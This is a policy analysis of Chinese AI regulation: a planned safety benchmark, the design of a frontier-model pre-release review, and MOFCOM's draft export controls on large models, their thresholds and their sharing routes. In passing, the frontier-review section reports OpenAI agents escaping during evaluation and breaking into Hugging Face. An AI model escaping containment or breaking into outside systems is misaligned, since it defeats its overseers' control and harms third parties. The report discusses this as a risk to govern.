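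In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, because it considered the current frameworks inadequate. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the six qualities the benchmark will cover: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its designers also plan to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the centre helped to draft, has the same number of risks and categories, so the benchmark probably adds no new ones. It should make the tests harder to cheat, since it will include automated stress tests and attempts to jailbreak the model. But Chen doesn't mention biological weapons or a model's ability to attack other systems.

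Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, made the broadest announcement on 3 November, saying that China was preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. Developers would have to manage risks more strictly and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. They would get a transition period and, in some industries, could experiment under supervision. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* describes the plan as one of the world's fullest sets of guidelines against loss of control. That may prove correct, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of the coverage, notes that the press reports contain neither a text nor a date. Wang also said that China would keep encouraging open development of AI until 2030.

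No Chinese authority appears to have proposed a mandatory review of frontier models before release. The legal experts who suggested a tiered system for open-source AI in May were giving their own views, and Reuters's sources on the summer talks described limits on foreign access but did not say that anyone would test the models. The NDRC's standards come closest, because they would apply from the development stage. But a standard can specify how a developer should test its own model without giving any official the power to stop a release.

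### Could the existing system simply grow?

Some people think China hardly needs a new system for reviewing models before release. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and there is a decent case for it. The CAC has years of experience, the companies know its officials, and it has shown it can keep a product off the market. Article 16 of the measures already calls for different rules for different types and grades of AI, so a frontier tier would fit naturally there. The inspection powers are also useful because they cover training data and algorithms, and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Regulators could add questions on hacking or biology to the standard without waiting for a new law.

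The CAC supervises services, so better review questions would not cover a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights and has no service to file, even though the danger may come from those weights. To cover such a developer, the agencies would have to rewrite Article 2 so that the duty begins when a developer first gives anyone outside the company access to the model, wherever that person lives. They would also need different penalties, because the measures provide for warnings, correction orders and the suspension of a service, and suspending a service does not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

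A frontier review would also differ from the existing system in scale and in the skills it requires. Provincial offices check hundreds of services a year for forbidden content, while a frontier review would cover perhaps a dozen models. Each might need weeks of work by people who know how to break into computers or handle pathogens. Sending that work through the same offices would probably add little besides paperwork.

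The draft rules on AI ethics review that the industry ministry and other bodies published in August 2025 are a less obvious basis for a frontier review, but they might suit it better. As Mondaq describes them, projects on a special list would need a second review by outside experts after passing the first. The list already includes research on highly autonomous decision systems, and officials can change it as the technology changes. Because the duty would apply to research and development, it would cover a model whether the developer later offers it as a service in China, posts the weights or sells it abroad. But an ethics committee examines a project's plan, and what a large model can do often becomes clear only after training, so a frontier review would also need a later stage to examine the finished model.

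A single AI law could settle all of this. The NDRC said in July that it would speed up work on one, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸發改委：AI相關行業保持30%以上的高增長*. Until there is a draft, the existing system is best seen as a source of experience and staff for a frontier review. It already includes some of the practices such a review would need, but the review would also need a new legal duty and new tests.

### What a frontier review would need

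The review would first need a rule for deciding which models it covers. A threshold for training compute is the easiest rule to write. The draft export catalogue's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was above every estimate for a released Chinese model in October 2026, so a review that used it would have covered none of them. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the largest current models, but it could miss a smaller one that gained much of its skill through distillation or was trained specifically for hacking. A rule based on capability would be more accurate, but models would have to be tested just to decide which ones needed a full review. The practical answer is probably to use both. Every developer above a modest compute threshold would run a short set of standard tests and report the scores, and a high score would lead to the full review. Developers would be tempted to run those tests carelessly, so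 officials would have to repeat some of them without warning.

A review just before release comes too late to prevent accidents inside the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July escaped while the company was still evaluating them. A developer should therefore have to report a high score as soon as it sees one, even if it has no plans to release the model.

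Testers then need access to the model in the form an attacker would have. For an open-weight release, that means the weights, with permission to retrain them and remove the refusals. If testers see only the finished chatbot, they will measure the developer's safeguards and learn little about what the model can do without them. The existing practice of testing raw answers is a small step toward this kind of access. Developers will reasonably worry about theft, since an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing they own. Testing on the developer's own premises reduces that risk, but it also makes it easier for a developer to show the testers one version and release another. For open weights, testers can easily compute a digital fingerprint of the file they examined, and anyone can then check that the published file matches. Outsiders cannot make that check on a model behind an API, so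 inspectors would have to return from time to time.

Finding qualified testers may be the hardest part. China has plenty of computer security expertise, and several bodies that helped draft the national standard could contribute, including the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the public security ministry. But the drafters include no specialised biosecurity institute. Independence is also a problem. The companies understand the models best but want to release them, while the security agencies might not disclose a model's hacking ability because they want to use it. Mixed teams that include a few academics would help, as would publishing a summary of the results without details that amount to instructions for misuse.

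A deadline would protect developers, because without one officials could block a model without giving a reason, just by never finishing the review. If the review took the two months that Beijing reports for an ordinary filing, it would use up a third of the roughly six months between Moonshot's major releases. That might be acceptable for a flagship model but not for every small improvement. However, if models were approved automatically when the deadline passed, dangerous ones would get through whenever the testers fell behind. It would be better to give the testers a few weeks, let them extend the review once with written reasons, and have a named official make the final decision.

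That official must be able to refuse a release, and preferably also to approve a restricted one. A model that is too dangerous to offer as a download may be acceptable through an API, or for a limited group that defends software, which is roughly how Anthropic released Mythos. If the only choices are approval and a ban, officials will approve almost everything, because banning a national champion's flagship model is a very large decision. The pressure to approve would be strong in China. When the NDRC promised to speed up the AI law, it also boasted that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than ten billion times. The final decision on whether to allow a download should not belong to a body that counts downloads as a success. Officials could equally use safety as an excuse to favour one company over another, or to hold back a model for reasons of trade. Written reasons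 and a right of appeal would make that harder to hide, although Chinese courts rarely overrule the state on anything it calls national security.

Finally, the review needs a rule for later versions. Under the national standard, a developer organises a new in-house assessment after an "important" update, and the developer decides which updates are important. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October, when more than a thousand services were on its list. Some developers may have filed new versions as new services, but many updates must have been released without a new review by the regulator. For frontier models, the developer could repeat the standard tests after every new round of training and return to full review if the scores rose by more than a fixed amount. The comparison should always be with the last version that the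 testers examined in full, because otherwise a developer could spread a large gain over many small updates.

No such rule can cover the versions that other people make after an open release. Someone abroad can retrain the model for hacking, or connect it to better tools, without any obligation to the Chinese authorities. The testers would have to try this themselves before release, with a realistic budget, and leave a margin for methods that nobody has thought of yet. They could easily make the margin too small and approve a dangerous model, which could not be recalled once released. An overly large margin is just as easy to set, and would block a harmless release; the testers might never find out that they were mistaken.

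## Export controls: which models and technologies the draft covers

Under the draft catalogue, a developer would need a licence to send a large model's core technology abroad if the model met any one of three tests, which concern the computation used to train it, its number of parameters and its place in public rankings. Separate entries cover AI agents, hacking tools, chips, computing clusters and models trained on sensitive data.

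The ministries appear to have issued no final version by early December 2026. Ding and Anderson still called the rules a draft proposal in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, two days after the comment period closed on 15 November. MOFCOM's Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments on the range of technologies and the technical thresholds, so any of the numbers could still change.

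Companies have had to use the draft's definitions since 16 October because exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology belongs on the interim register, according to MOFCOM's answers in IT之家.

### The legal basis and the two classes

Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law empowers MOFCOM to publish and revise the catalogue together with other ministries. The law's latest revision took effect in March 2026. The regulations on technology trade set out what an exporter of a listed technology must do.

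The list of restricted technologies is much longer than the list of prohibited ones, according to the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the July 2025 version. Companies can use the catalogue to check whether they need a licence, but not to predict whether they will get one, because other laws and regulations govern how officials decide.

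A single restricted entry can have large effects, as the TikTok dispute showed. In August 2020, the ministries restricted the export of algorithms that recommend personalised content based on data analysis. The entry did not name TikTok, but it fitted the algorithm that chooses each user's videos, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to include that algorithm in a sale. This allowed the Chinese government to block the deal that Washington wanted without banning anything.

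The 2020 entry described a kind of technology and set no numerical thresholds. Most of the 2026 entries have thresholds, which MOFCOM presents as an advantage because companies can see where the limits are. That is fair for several entries, but much less so for the one on large models, because one of its three tests is very vague.

### The 23 AI entries

Jincheng Tongda & Neal count 6 proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions among the AI entries. The table below follows Akin's description, which sometimes groups several entries under one heading.

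| Group | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models provided as services after training on core data | Models provided as services after training on important data; core technology of models that meet one of the three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence | Task planning, collaboration between agents, tool use and game-theoretic decisions, above set thresholds |
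| Hacking | AI that generates malicious code, evades defences and produces new variants, above set thresholds | AI that helps find vulnerabilities, if it meets set benchmarks |
| Forgeries and hidden messages | Systems that verify whether media are genuine, used against risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese network data, with at least 95 per cent accuracy and recall | Forgery detectors with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall; advanced methods of hiding information in images and video |
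| Voice and language | None | Recognition of speakers by voice; translation involving Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |
| Chips | None | Certain designs for AI chips and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for linking and managing more than 10,000 AI chips |

The export ban on forgery detectors starts at 95 per cent, while the licence requirement starts at 98 per cent. (Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, and recall is the share of forgeries that the system catches.) The thresholds differ because the ban covers only systems for one sensitive task, while the licence requirement covers any detector that is good enough. The rules for a 96 per cent detector therefore depend on its purpose. If a foreign newspaper wants it for checking readers' photographs, neither entry seems to apply. The percentages also mean little without an agreed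 set of test images, because every detector does better on crude forgeries.

For agents, the ministries look at how long a chain of tasks the system can carry out, how accurate it is, how often it succeeds and how well it can operate other software. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that calling a product an agent is not enough to bring it under the controls. An agent usually consists of a language model and software that gives the model tools and instructions, and the success rate depends on both. A company could therefore export the software while it works with a mediocre model and the agent falls below the threshold. The customer could then connect a better model and have an agent that would have needed a licence.

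The hacking entries are hardest to apply to general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which are good at hacking although nobody designed them for it. Akin describes the banned technology as "capable of attacking" critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If capability alone is enough, a strong enough Chinese model could fall under the ban even if its developer built it to write office software. Tencent and Moonshot may have had this risk in mind when they reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, a step Ding and Anderson link to the proposal.

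For chips, the ministries would control design methods. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions 2.5-dimensional and three-dimensional AI chips. In a 2.5-dimensional design, several chips sit side by side on a shared base with very short connections between them. In a three-dimensional design, they are stacked. Both designs improve performance without smaller transistors, which matters to China because it has trouble buying the machines needed to make those transistors. Finished chips are not covered, because MOFCOM says the catalogue excludes products made with the listed technologies. The solar entries are stricter because they also cover key production equipment, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider unusual for a technology catalogue.

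The cluster entries cover four problems in training one model on more than 10,000 chips: exchanging data quickly between chips, continuing the training when some chips fail, scheduling the traffic between them, and sharing the work among chips of different makes. Methods for solving these problems would be useful to a foreign developer with fewer good chips than it wants.

### What the large-model entry controls

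The entry covers the "core technology" of a large model. ChinaTalk gives the items:

- the weights
- key checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from which someone else could continue the training in another direction
- the underlying source code
- the architecture, meaning how the parts of the network fit together
- methods for training the model faster or with fewer resources
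- methods for making the finished model answer faster and at lower cost.

A company can export any one of these without the others. If an engineer in Hangzhou sends a partner in Singapore the training code for a large model but none of its weights, that is still an export of core technology, provided the model meets one of the tests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to look for such partial transfers.

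The methods will be hard to separate from a company's other work. A method for running a two-trillion-parameter model efficiently usually works on a smaller model too. Since the tests apply to models, the same code would presumably need a licence as part of the large model but not as part of the small one. A company could claim that it was exporting the code as part of the small model, and an official would have difficulty proving otherwise.

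The core technology of a model needs a licence if at least one of these is true:

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) to train the model.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. The model has reached a "global leading" level of capability.

The third test is whether a model is at the global leading level, which a note to the entry defines as ranking in the world's top 10 in public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations, Chinese or foreign, or by large industrial platforms. The evaluations can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or global call volume (how often users send the model requests). This list ends with "others", so it is open-ended. According to Akin, the test applies to the model's ranking at the time of export.

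### How much training 10²⁶ operations is

Developers rarely publish the compute they used, but a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter used, and calculating how to correct that parameter takes roughly four more operations.

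In a conventional model, N is simply the total number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model it is much smaller, because most of the network is idle at any moment. One of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, carries both numbers in its name: 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active. Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 95 billion, or 570 billion, operations. To reach 10²⁶, Alibaba would have to train the model on

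10²⁶ ÷ (5.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

which is about 175 trillion. The model meets the size test as soon as its designers settle on 2.4 trillion parameters, before they have trained it on anything.

If the model used all 2.4 trillion parameters on every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 7 trillion tokens. The two thresholds are therefore fairly close together for conventional models, but very far apart for the designs that Chinese companies prefer. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would correspond to about 35 trillion tokens for a model of this shape. To reach 10²⁶, Alibaba would need five times as much text, or would have to train on the same text repeatedly, which helps less each time.

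The formula is only a rough guide because it omits some of the computation needed to process long documents and treats training as a single pass through the text. Modern developers add a stage in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes, which can take a lot of computing power. They also run experiments that fail and use other models to write training text. Neither Akin nor ChinaTalk mentions a rule for counting this computation. The omission matters little while the largest Chinese models are at a fifth of the threshold, but a developer at nine tenths of it would have an incentive to choose the most favourable counting method.

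### Which test applies to which model

In October 2026 the compute test did not apply to any released Chinese model. The size test applied to Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 from the search company Baidu, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. No model from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi or the delivery company Meituan had more than two trillion parameters, though each had at least one model with nearly one trillion or more.

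For models below two trillion, coverage depends on the ranking test. One of the best-known rankings is Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives its lists for 12 to 18 October. The highest-ranked Chinese model overall was Kimi K3 in its strongest setting, in 16th place, so no Chinese model would have met the test on that list. However, Kimi K3 was 10th on the list for code, and a version of Qwen 3.8 Max was 10th on the list for front-end work, which means building the visible part of websites.

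SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking that tests models on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, programming and avoiding invented facts, gives quite different results. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports its November results for 19 models from around the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among the Chinese models, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. HK01 names 14 Chinese models on the list, so at most five are foreign, which puts DeepSeek's model 7th or higher and Z.ai's 8th or higher. Both would meet the test if SuperCLUE counts as mainstream, although GLM-5.3 was only 27th overall on Arena.

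| Model | Two trillion parameters? | Rankings | Test that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 10th for code on Arena in October | Size, and also ranking |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Yes | One version 10th for front-end work on Arena in October | Size, and also ranking |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Yes | Makes no difference | Size |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Yes | Makes no difference | Size |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | 7th or higher on SuperCLUE; 26th for code on Arena | Ranking, if SuperCLUE counts |
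| GLM-5.3 | No | 8th or higher on SuperCLUE; 27th overall on Arena | Ranking, if SuperCLUE counts |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | No | 11th for code on Arena, one point behind 10th | Ranking, if a near-tie counts |

The call-volume criterion would widen the test further. Yicai's *AI进化速递丨中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五* (2026) reported in August that Chinese products held the top five places worldwide by call volume. All five would presumably meet the test on this criterion alone. Cheap models attract many requests, so, as ChinaTalk points out, the criterion could cover models that are not especially capable.

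Together, the three tests leave few well-known Chinese flagship models clearly outside the entry. But the draft excludes technology that is already public, so if a developer has published a model's weights, the tests matter only for what it has kept private.

### Models trained on sensitive data

Two further entries concern the data used to train a model. Chinese law classes data as "important" if a leak could harm national security or the public interest, and has a smaller, more sensitive class called "core data". The ministries would ban the export of large models that were trained on core data and provide services, and would require an export licence for those trained on important data.

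Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who work from the draft's own annex, treat the data entries as separate grounds for control and describe the three tests of computation, size and ranking as alternatives to one another. This reading is better than that of some press accounts, which combine the data entries with the tests. Global Times, for example, wrote that the draft would ban exports of the "core technologies" of large models trained on key sensitive data. "Core technology" is the term from the entry with the size test, so a reader could conclude that the data rules apply only to very large models, or that a very large model needs a licence only if its developer used sensitive data.

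Even a model with seven billion parameters, which can run on a single graphics card and is far less capable than frontier models, could not be exported if its developer had trained it on core data. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters trained only on ordinary data would need a licence. If its developer had also used core data, the export ban would apply, with no option to seek a licence.

The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, and it has three further conditions:

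- The important data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned.
- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce the important data in its answers.

The second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. Jincheng Tongda & Neal mention no exception for core data. They also warn that these exceptions apply only to the important-data entry. A developer that stays within the 0.1 per cent limit still needs a licence if its model has two trillion parameters.

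The 0.1 per cent limit allows more important data in models with larger training sets. If officials measure it in tokens, a model trained on 35 trillion tokens could include 35 billion tokens of important data, or 350,000 books at about 100,000 tokens a book. A small specialised model trained on 10 billion tokens could include only 100 books' worth. For large models, the draft therefore has to rely mainly on its other conditions, which are hard to check. Testers can show that a model reproduces a secret document by getting it to do so once, but they cannot rule this out, because they cannot try every question that might prompt it.

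Retraining also makes it unclear how to calculate a model's share of important data. A company might take a published model that somebody else trained on 35 trillion tokens and train it further on one billion tokens of confidential records about the power grid. Those records would make up about 0.003 per cent of all the model's training data, but 100 per cent of the data the company itself used. The second measure makes more sense, because the records are the only reason to control the company's version. Unless the ministries settle this in the final text, companies will naturally use the first.

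The entries cover models that "provide services" after training on such data. A literal reading might exclude a model that a company developed for its own use and then sold abroad without offering it as a service. The ministries are unlikely to want that result, since the sale would carry the same risk.

### Problems with the three tests

The ranking test may be the broadest of the three and is the least predictable. The draft does not name the organisations whose rankings count, and ChinaTalk points out that ranking bodies often disagree because they use different tests and scoring methods. A model is also more likely to make the top 10 when fewer models are ranked. SuperCLUE lists 19 models, so more than half are in its top 10. A platform that compared only ten systems for drafting Chinese contracts would put all ten there.

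Lists also differ in what they count as one model. Arena ranks the same model separately at different settings, and in October two of Anthropic's models each took two of the overall top 10 places. Small gaps in score can also decide whether a model makes the top 10. Xiaomi's model missed the top 10 for code by one point, though its score had a margin of error of 18 points. ITHome reports that Arena treats scores within the margin of error as ties, so it is unclear whether Xiaomi's model was 10th or 11th.

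A model's ranking can also change within weeks. The version of Qwen 3.8 Max that was 10th for front-end work in mid-October had fallen to 20th by the week of 16 to 22 November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Newer models, most of them American, had overtaken it, though Alibaba's own Qwen4 Max had entered at 9th. That version presumably has over two trillion parameters anyway, but a smaller model in the same position would have needed a licence in October and perhaps not in November. Its developer could wait for Google or OpenAI to release something better and then export. A year-long contract for regular deliveries would be worse, because each delivery might have a different legal status.

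The test also works badly for unreleased models, because they have no public ranking. A developer could send a model's weights to a foreign customer under a private licence before the model was ranked, and only the other two tests could stop this.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange already uses rankings in a similar way in *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, its guideline for AI model companies that want to sell shares before they have much revenue. The exchange expects these companies to discuss their place in "mainstream" Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year as evidence that they lead their industry. It does not name the evaluations either, but the vagueness does less harm there because companies can also point to many other things. A developer that cites a top-10 ranking in its share prospectus would struggle to argue to MOFCOM that the same ranking is too obscure to count.

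MOFCOM could fix most of this by publishing a list of the rankings that count and updating it on fixed dates. A model's status would then last until the next update. Companies would still try to influence the chosen rankings, as they already do.

The size test is much clearer, provided everyone counts the same parameters. ChinaTalk counts the total, which is surely what the ministries intend. If only active parameters counted, Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model would count as 95 billion, about a twentieth of the threshold, and the test would be useless. Developers could still avoid a limit based on total parameters. They could ship two models of 1.2 trillion parameters each, with a small program that sends each request to the more suitable one, and customers might see little difference from a single 2.4-trillion-parameter model. They could also train a model above the threshold, remove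 the experts that contribute least and export the remaining 1.9 trillion parameters. Removing experts doesn't reduce the compute used in training, so the compute test is harder to escape this way, but no Chinese model is near the compute threshold.

Designing a model with 1.95 trillion parameters from the start would be even simpler. The loss in quality compared with two trillion would be very small, and ChinaTalk expects that developers might try it. The ranking test limits the benefit, since a model good enough to cause concern will probably reach the top 10 of some list. The approach could still work for a model that its developer keeps off the public rankings.

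Both fixed numbers will also become outdated, in different ways. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters in January 2025. Less than two years later, four Chinese models had over two trillion, and ChinaTalk thinks it reasonable to expect the next releases from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass that size too. Within a few years, two trillion may be an ordinary size, and the ministries would be licensing models that are no longer advanced. Developers also keep getting better results from smaller models, so a future model with 500 billion parameters might outperform today's Kimi K3 and still be well below the threshold.

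The compute threshold could start to matter with the next generation. The largest of Alibaba's planned models would have ten trillion parameters. If the proportion of active parameters were the same as in the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, about 400 billion would be active. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would then take around 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and training it on 42 trillion would take about 10²⁶. It is unclear whether Alibaba can get enough chips for that.

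The ranking test does not go out of date in this way, because there is always a top 10. But it could keep a model under control even when dozens of others are nearly as good and the technology is widely known. MOFCOM's promise to remove outdated technologies would help only if revisions were frequent, and the previous one came 15 months before the October draft. At that pace, a new generation of models could pass either fixed threshold, or make it irrelevant, well before the ministries changed it.

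## Export controls: which ways of sharing a model need permission

Under the draft, a developer would need permission to offer a restricted model abroad only when doing so moves restricted technology out of China, according to MOFCOM's answers to reporters in IT之家. The developer would therefore need permission to send the model's weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to answer that customer's questions from a server in Beijing, because the technology stays in China.

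Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using only ordinary data, and has not yet released it. Its size alone would put it in the restricted class. The table shows how the ministries propose to treat each way of sharing it. None of these rules was in force by early December 2026, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the exemptions and simplified procedures yet.

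| Route | Who holds the weights | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website, run from China | The developer, in China | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or laptop | The user | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own servers abroad | The developer, abroad | Automatic licence if the risk is controllable |
| Foreign-owned cloud | The foreign host | Probably an ordinary licence |
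| Private licence of the weights | The customer | Ordinary licence |
| Open release | Anyone | Automatic licence |

### Online services and on-device versions

The exemption for online services covers API calls, apps, websites and software that customers use over the internet. If the developer also sends these customers a model file or confidential technical documents, for example to help with integration, it has to assess those separately, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. China's rules on personal and important data still apply to the service, as do the laws of the customer's country.

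The location of the server also matters. Companies often run a service from a data centre near their customers so that it responds faster. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that moving restricted weights abroad needs its own legal analysis, even if users only get API access. If the Beijing company serves its Brazilian customers from Singapore, copying the weights to Singapore is an export, but selling those customers API access is not. The law firm advises both sides to record what is transferred and to agree on what happens if access ends.

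The main difficulty with on-device versions is that MOFCOM does not define "lightweight". At one byte per parameter, the Beijing company's model takes up 2.5 terabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would only shrink the file to 1.25 terabytes, with some loss of quality, and the model would still have 2.5 trillion parameters. A phone version would therefore have to be a different model with perhaps a few billion parameters, often one trained on the large model's answers. Such a small model would rarely meet any of the draft's tests, so it would rarely need an exemption.

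The exemption matters more for models of intermediate size. A version with 300 billion parameters might run on an expensive workstation and rank in the world's top 10 for some specialised task. The developer could call this an on-device version, but an official could see it as the delivery of a restricted model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at what they deliver rather than rely on the label. A fixed limit on size would settle most cases, though officials would have to raise it as ordinary devices get more memory.

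### Servers abroad and private licences

MOFCOM treats it as an export when a developer puts a restricted model on its own servers abroad, even though the developer keeps ownership and control. It offers an automatic licence for the developer's own cloud and similar cases where the risk is relatively controllable. The ministries also offer one for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad.

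Few start-ups can afford to build a data centre, so many rent machines. A developer might have sole control of the rented machines and encrypt everything on them, but it would not have built the centre or own it. It is unclear whether such a developer would qualify for an automatic licence.

Training abroad complicates the question of permission, and Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on rented computing power outside China. If a company trains a model entirely in Malaysia, the finished weights have never been in China and so have not left it. However, the training code and model design have probably left China, and they count as core technology too. The draft also promises automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, but it is not clear that a company renting foreign machines without a partner is doing joint research. If the test is movement out of China, the company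 would also have a reason to keep a copy of the weights in Malaysia, because it might need a licence to send them abroad again if its only copy were in Beijing.

On a foreign-owned cloud, such as the Amazon service that offers Z.ai's models, the host has a copy of the weights. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, overseas deployment generally requires a licence, and the only automatic licence it mentions is for the developer's own cloud. But MOFCOM gives the developer's own cloud as an example of controllable risk, so other cases could qualify. A developer could argue that a foreign cloud is just as safe if its hardware encrypts the weights so that even the host can't read them. Officials would then have to decide how much they trust the hardware and the company that runs it.

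Privately licensing a model's weights to a foreign customer is the clearest case of an export, and it would need an ordinary export licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this applies even if the developer keeps the intellectual property, because the regulations on technology trade also cover technical services and licences to use a technology. For example, a bank in Dubai that runs the model on its own machines has received the technology. Greenberg Traurig expects that a contract for a hosted service may be easier to perform than one that requires the developer to deliver weights. But a hosted service would not suit customers who want the weights so that they do not have to send their data to someone else's server.

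### Open release

The ministries' proposal would exempt technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers. According to Akin, this exemption applies to all the AI entries, including the banned ones. A developer publishing restricted technology for the first time would receive an automatic licence. Greenberg Traurig stresses that a first release does not count as "already public". OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, likewise describes publishing a new model as an export that can go ahead as soon as the developer reports it.

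Anyone can therefore keep hosting the published weights of Kimi K3, but the Beijing company in the example would need a licence before uploading its model. If the company publishes only the weights, its training code and saved intermediate versions remain subject to export controls.

Even an automatic licence gives the state some power before the release, because the developer has to tell officials that the model exists and that it wants to publish it. Officials can then ask questions or decide that the model does not qualify. They can also call the company and suggest that it wait, which a large Chinese company would find hard to ignore. Their legal power is unclear because, as Greenberg Traurig notes, the ministries have yet to define the procedure and the criteria. Officials would have almost no legal power if they had to grant the licence within two days, but a great deal if they could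 move any application to the ordinary procedure.

Regulators can do very little after a model's weights are released. Nobody can recall the weights, and later transfers of the same file need no licence because of the public-domain exclusion.

The automatic licence is available only for restricted technology. If the Beijing company had trained its model on core data, it could not lawfully publish the weights once the ban took effect, and no licence would be available. But officials would have trouble checking whether it had used core data in the time an automatic licence allows, because a large model's training data can run to tens of trillions of tokens, too many to search for state secrets that quickly. They would have to trust the developer's declaration or take longer, in which case the licence would no longer be automatic in practice.

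The proposal also makes it easier to publish the weights than to sell them to one customer. The company would need an ordinary licence to deliver its model to the bank in Dubai, but only an automatic one to publish it. If officials refused the ordinary licence, the company could publish the model and then deliver the same file to the bank with no licence. This difference makes no sense as a way to keep dangerous technology from malicious users. There is still a case for it, because a public release also benefits Chinese developers, and MOFCOM says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem.

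Officials could reduce this problem by defining open-sourcing strictly, but a definition that required the training code and data would exclude nearly all Chinese "open-source" models, because most are only open-weight. A looser definition would have to deal with models that are only partly open. A developer might approve each person before they can download the weights, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. Either arrangement could amount to private licensing, even if the model is listed on a public web page.

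Modified versions of published models raise a similar problem. Suppose Alibaba retrains one of its open-weight models for a foreign hospital. The new version is not public, so it would presumably need a licence if it had more than two trillion parameters. Alibaba could instead train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves, and send the hospital only that. The adapter might have a thousandth of the original's parameters, and the hospital could download the original itself. It is unclear whether the adapter counts as core technology of a large model. This matters to many companies because adapters are a cheap and common way to customise a model.

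### Why developers may hurry

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the revised catalogue takes effect, because published technology is exempt. A model that is public by then will never need an export licence for its weights. Until then, its developer at most has to register the release.

The less developers trust the promise of an automatic licence, the stronger their incentive to publish early. If they believe the promise, publishing early saves them only some paperwork and may mean giving up weeks of testing. If they suspect that officials will use the licence to delay releases, they gain much more by publishing early. Developers that mainly sell access to a closed model have little reason to hurry, because publication would give away their product and their API is already exempt.

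The incentive is strongest for technology that the ministries propose to ban, because its developers cannot expect an automatic licence later and the public-domain exclusion covers banned technology too. Someone who published a hacking system in November 2026 might therefore put it permanently outside the new controls, though other laws, such as those on state secrets or data security, could still forbid the release. It is also unclear whether technology counts as public if it was leaked or published illegally. If it does, one leak or illegal release would let everyone else export the same technology. Otherwise, Chinese companies could need a licence to send abroad a file that any foreigner can already download.

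### Interim registration

While the catalogue remains a draft, the only new duty is to register exports beforehand. MOFCOM's announcement lists four situations in which an exporter of any of the 40 technologies must do so:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, by selling a patent for example.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign one.
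4. MOFCOM requires registration by a notice or similar means.

Only the first three specify in advance what companies must register. Under the fourth, MOFCOM can extend this duty to other cases, and might be able to do so by notifying a single company.

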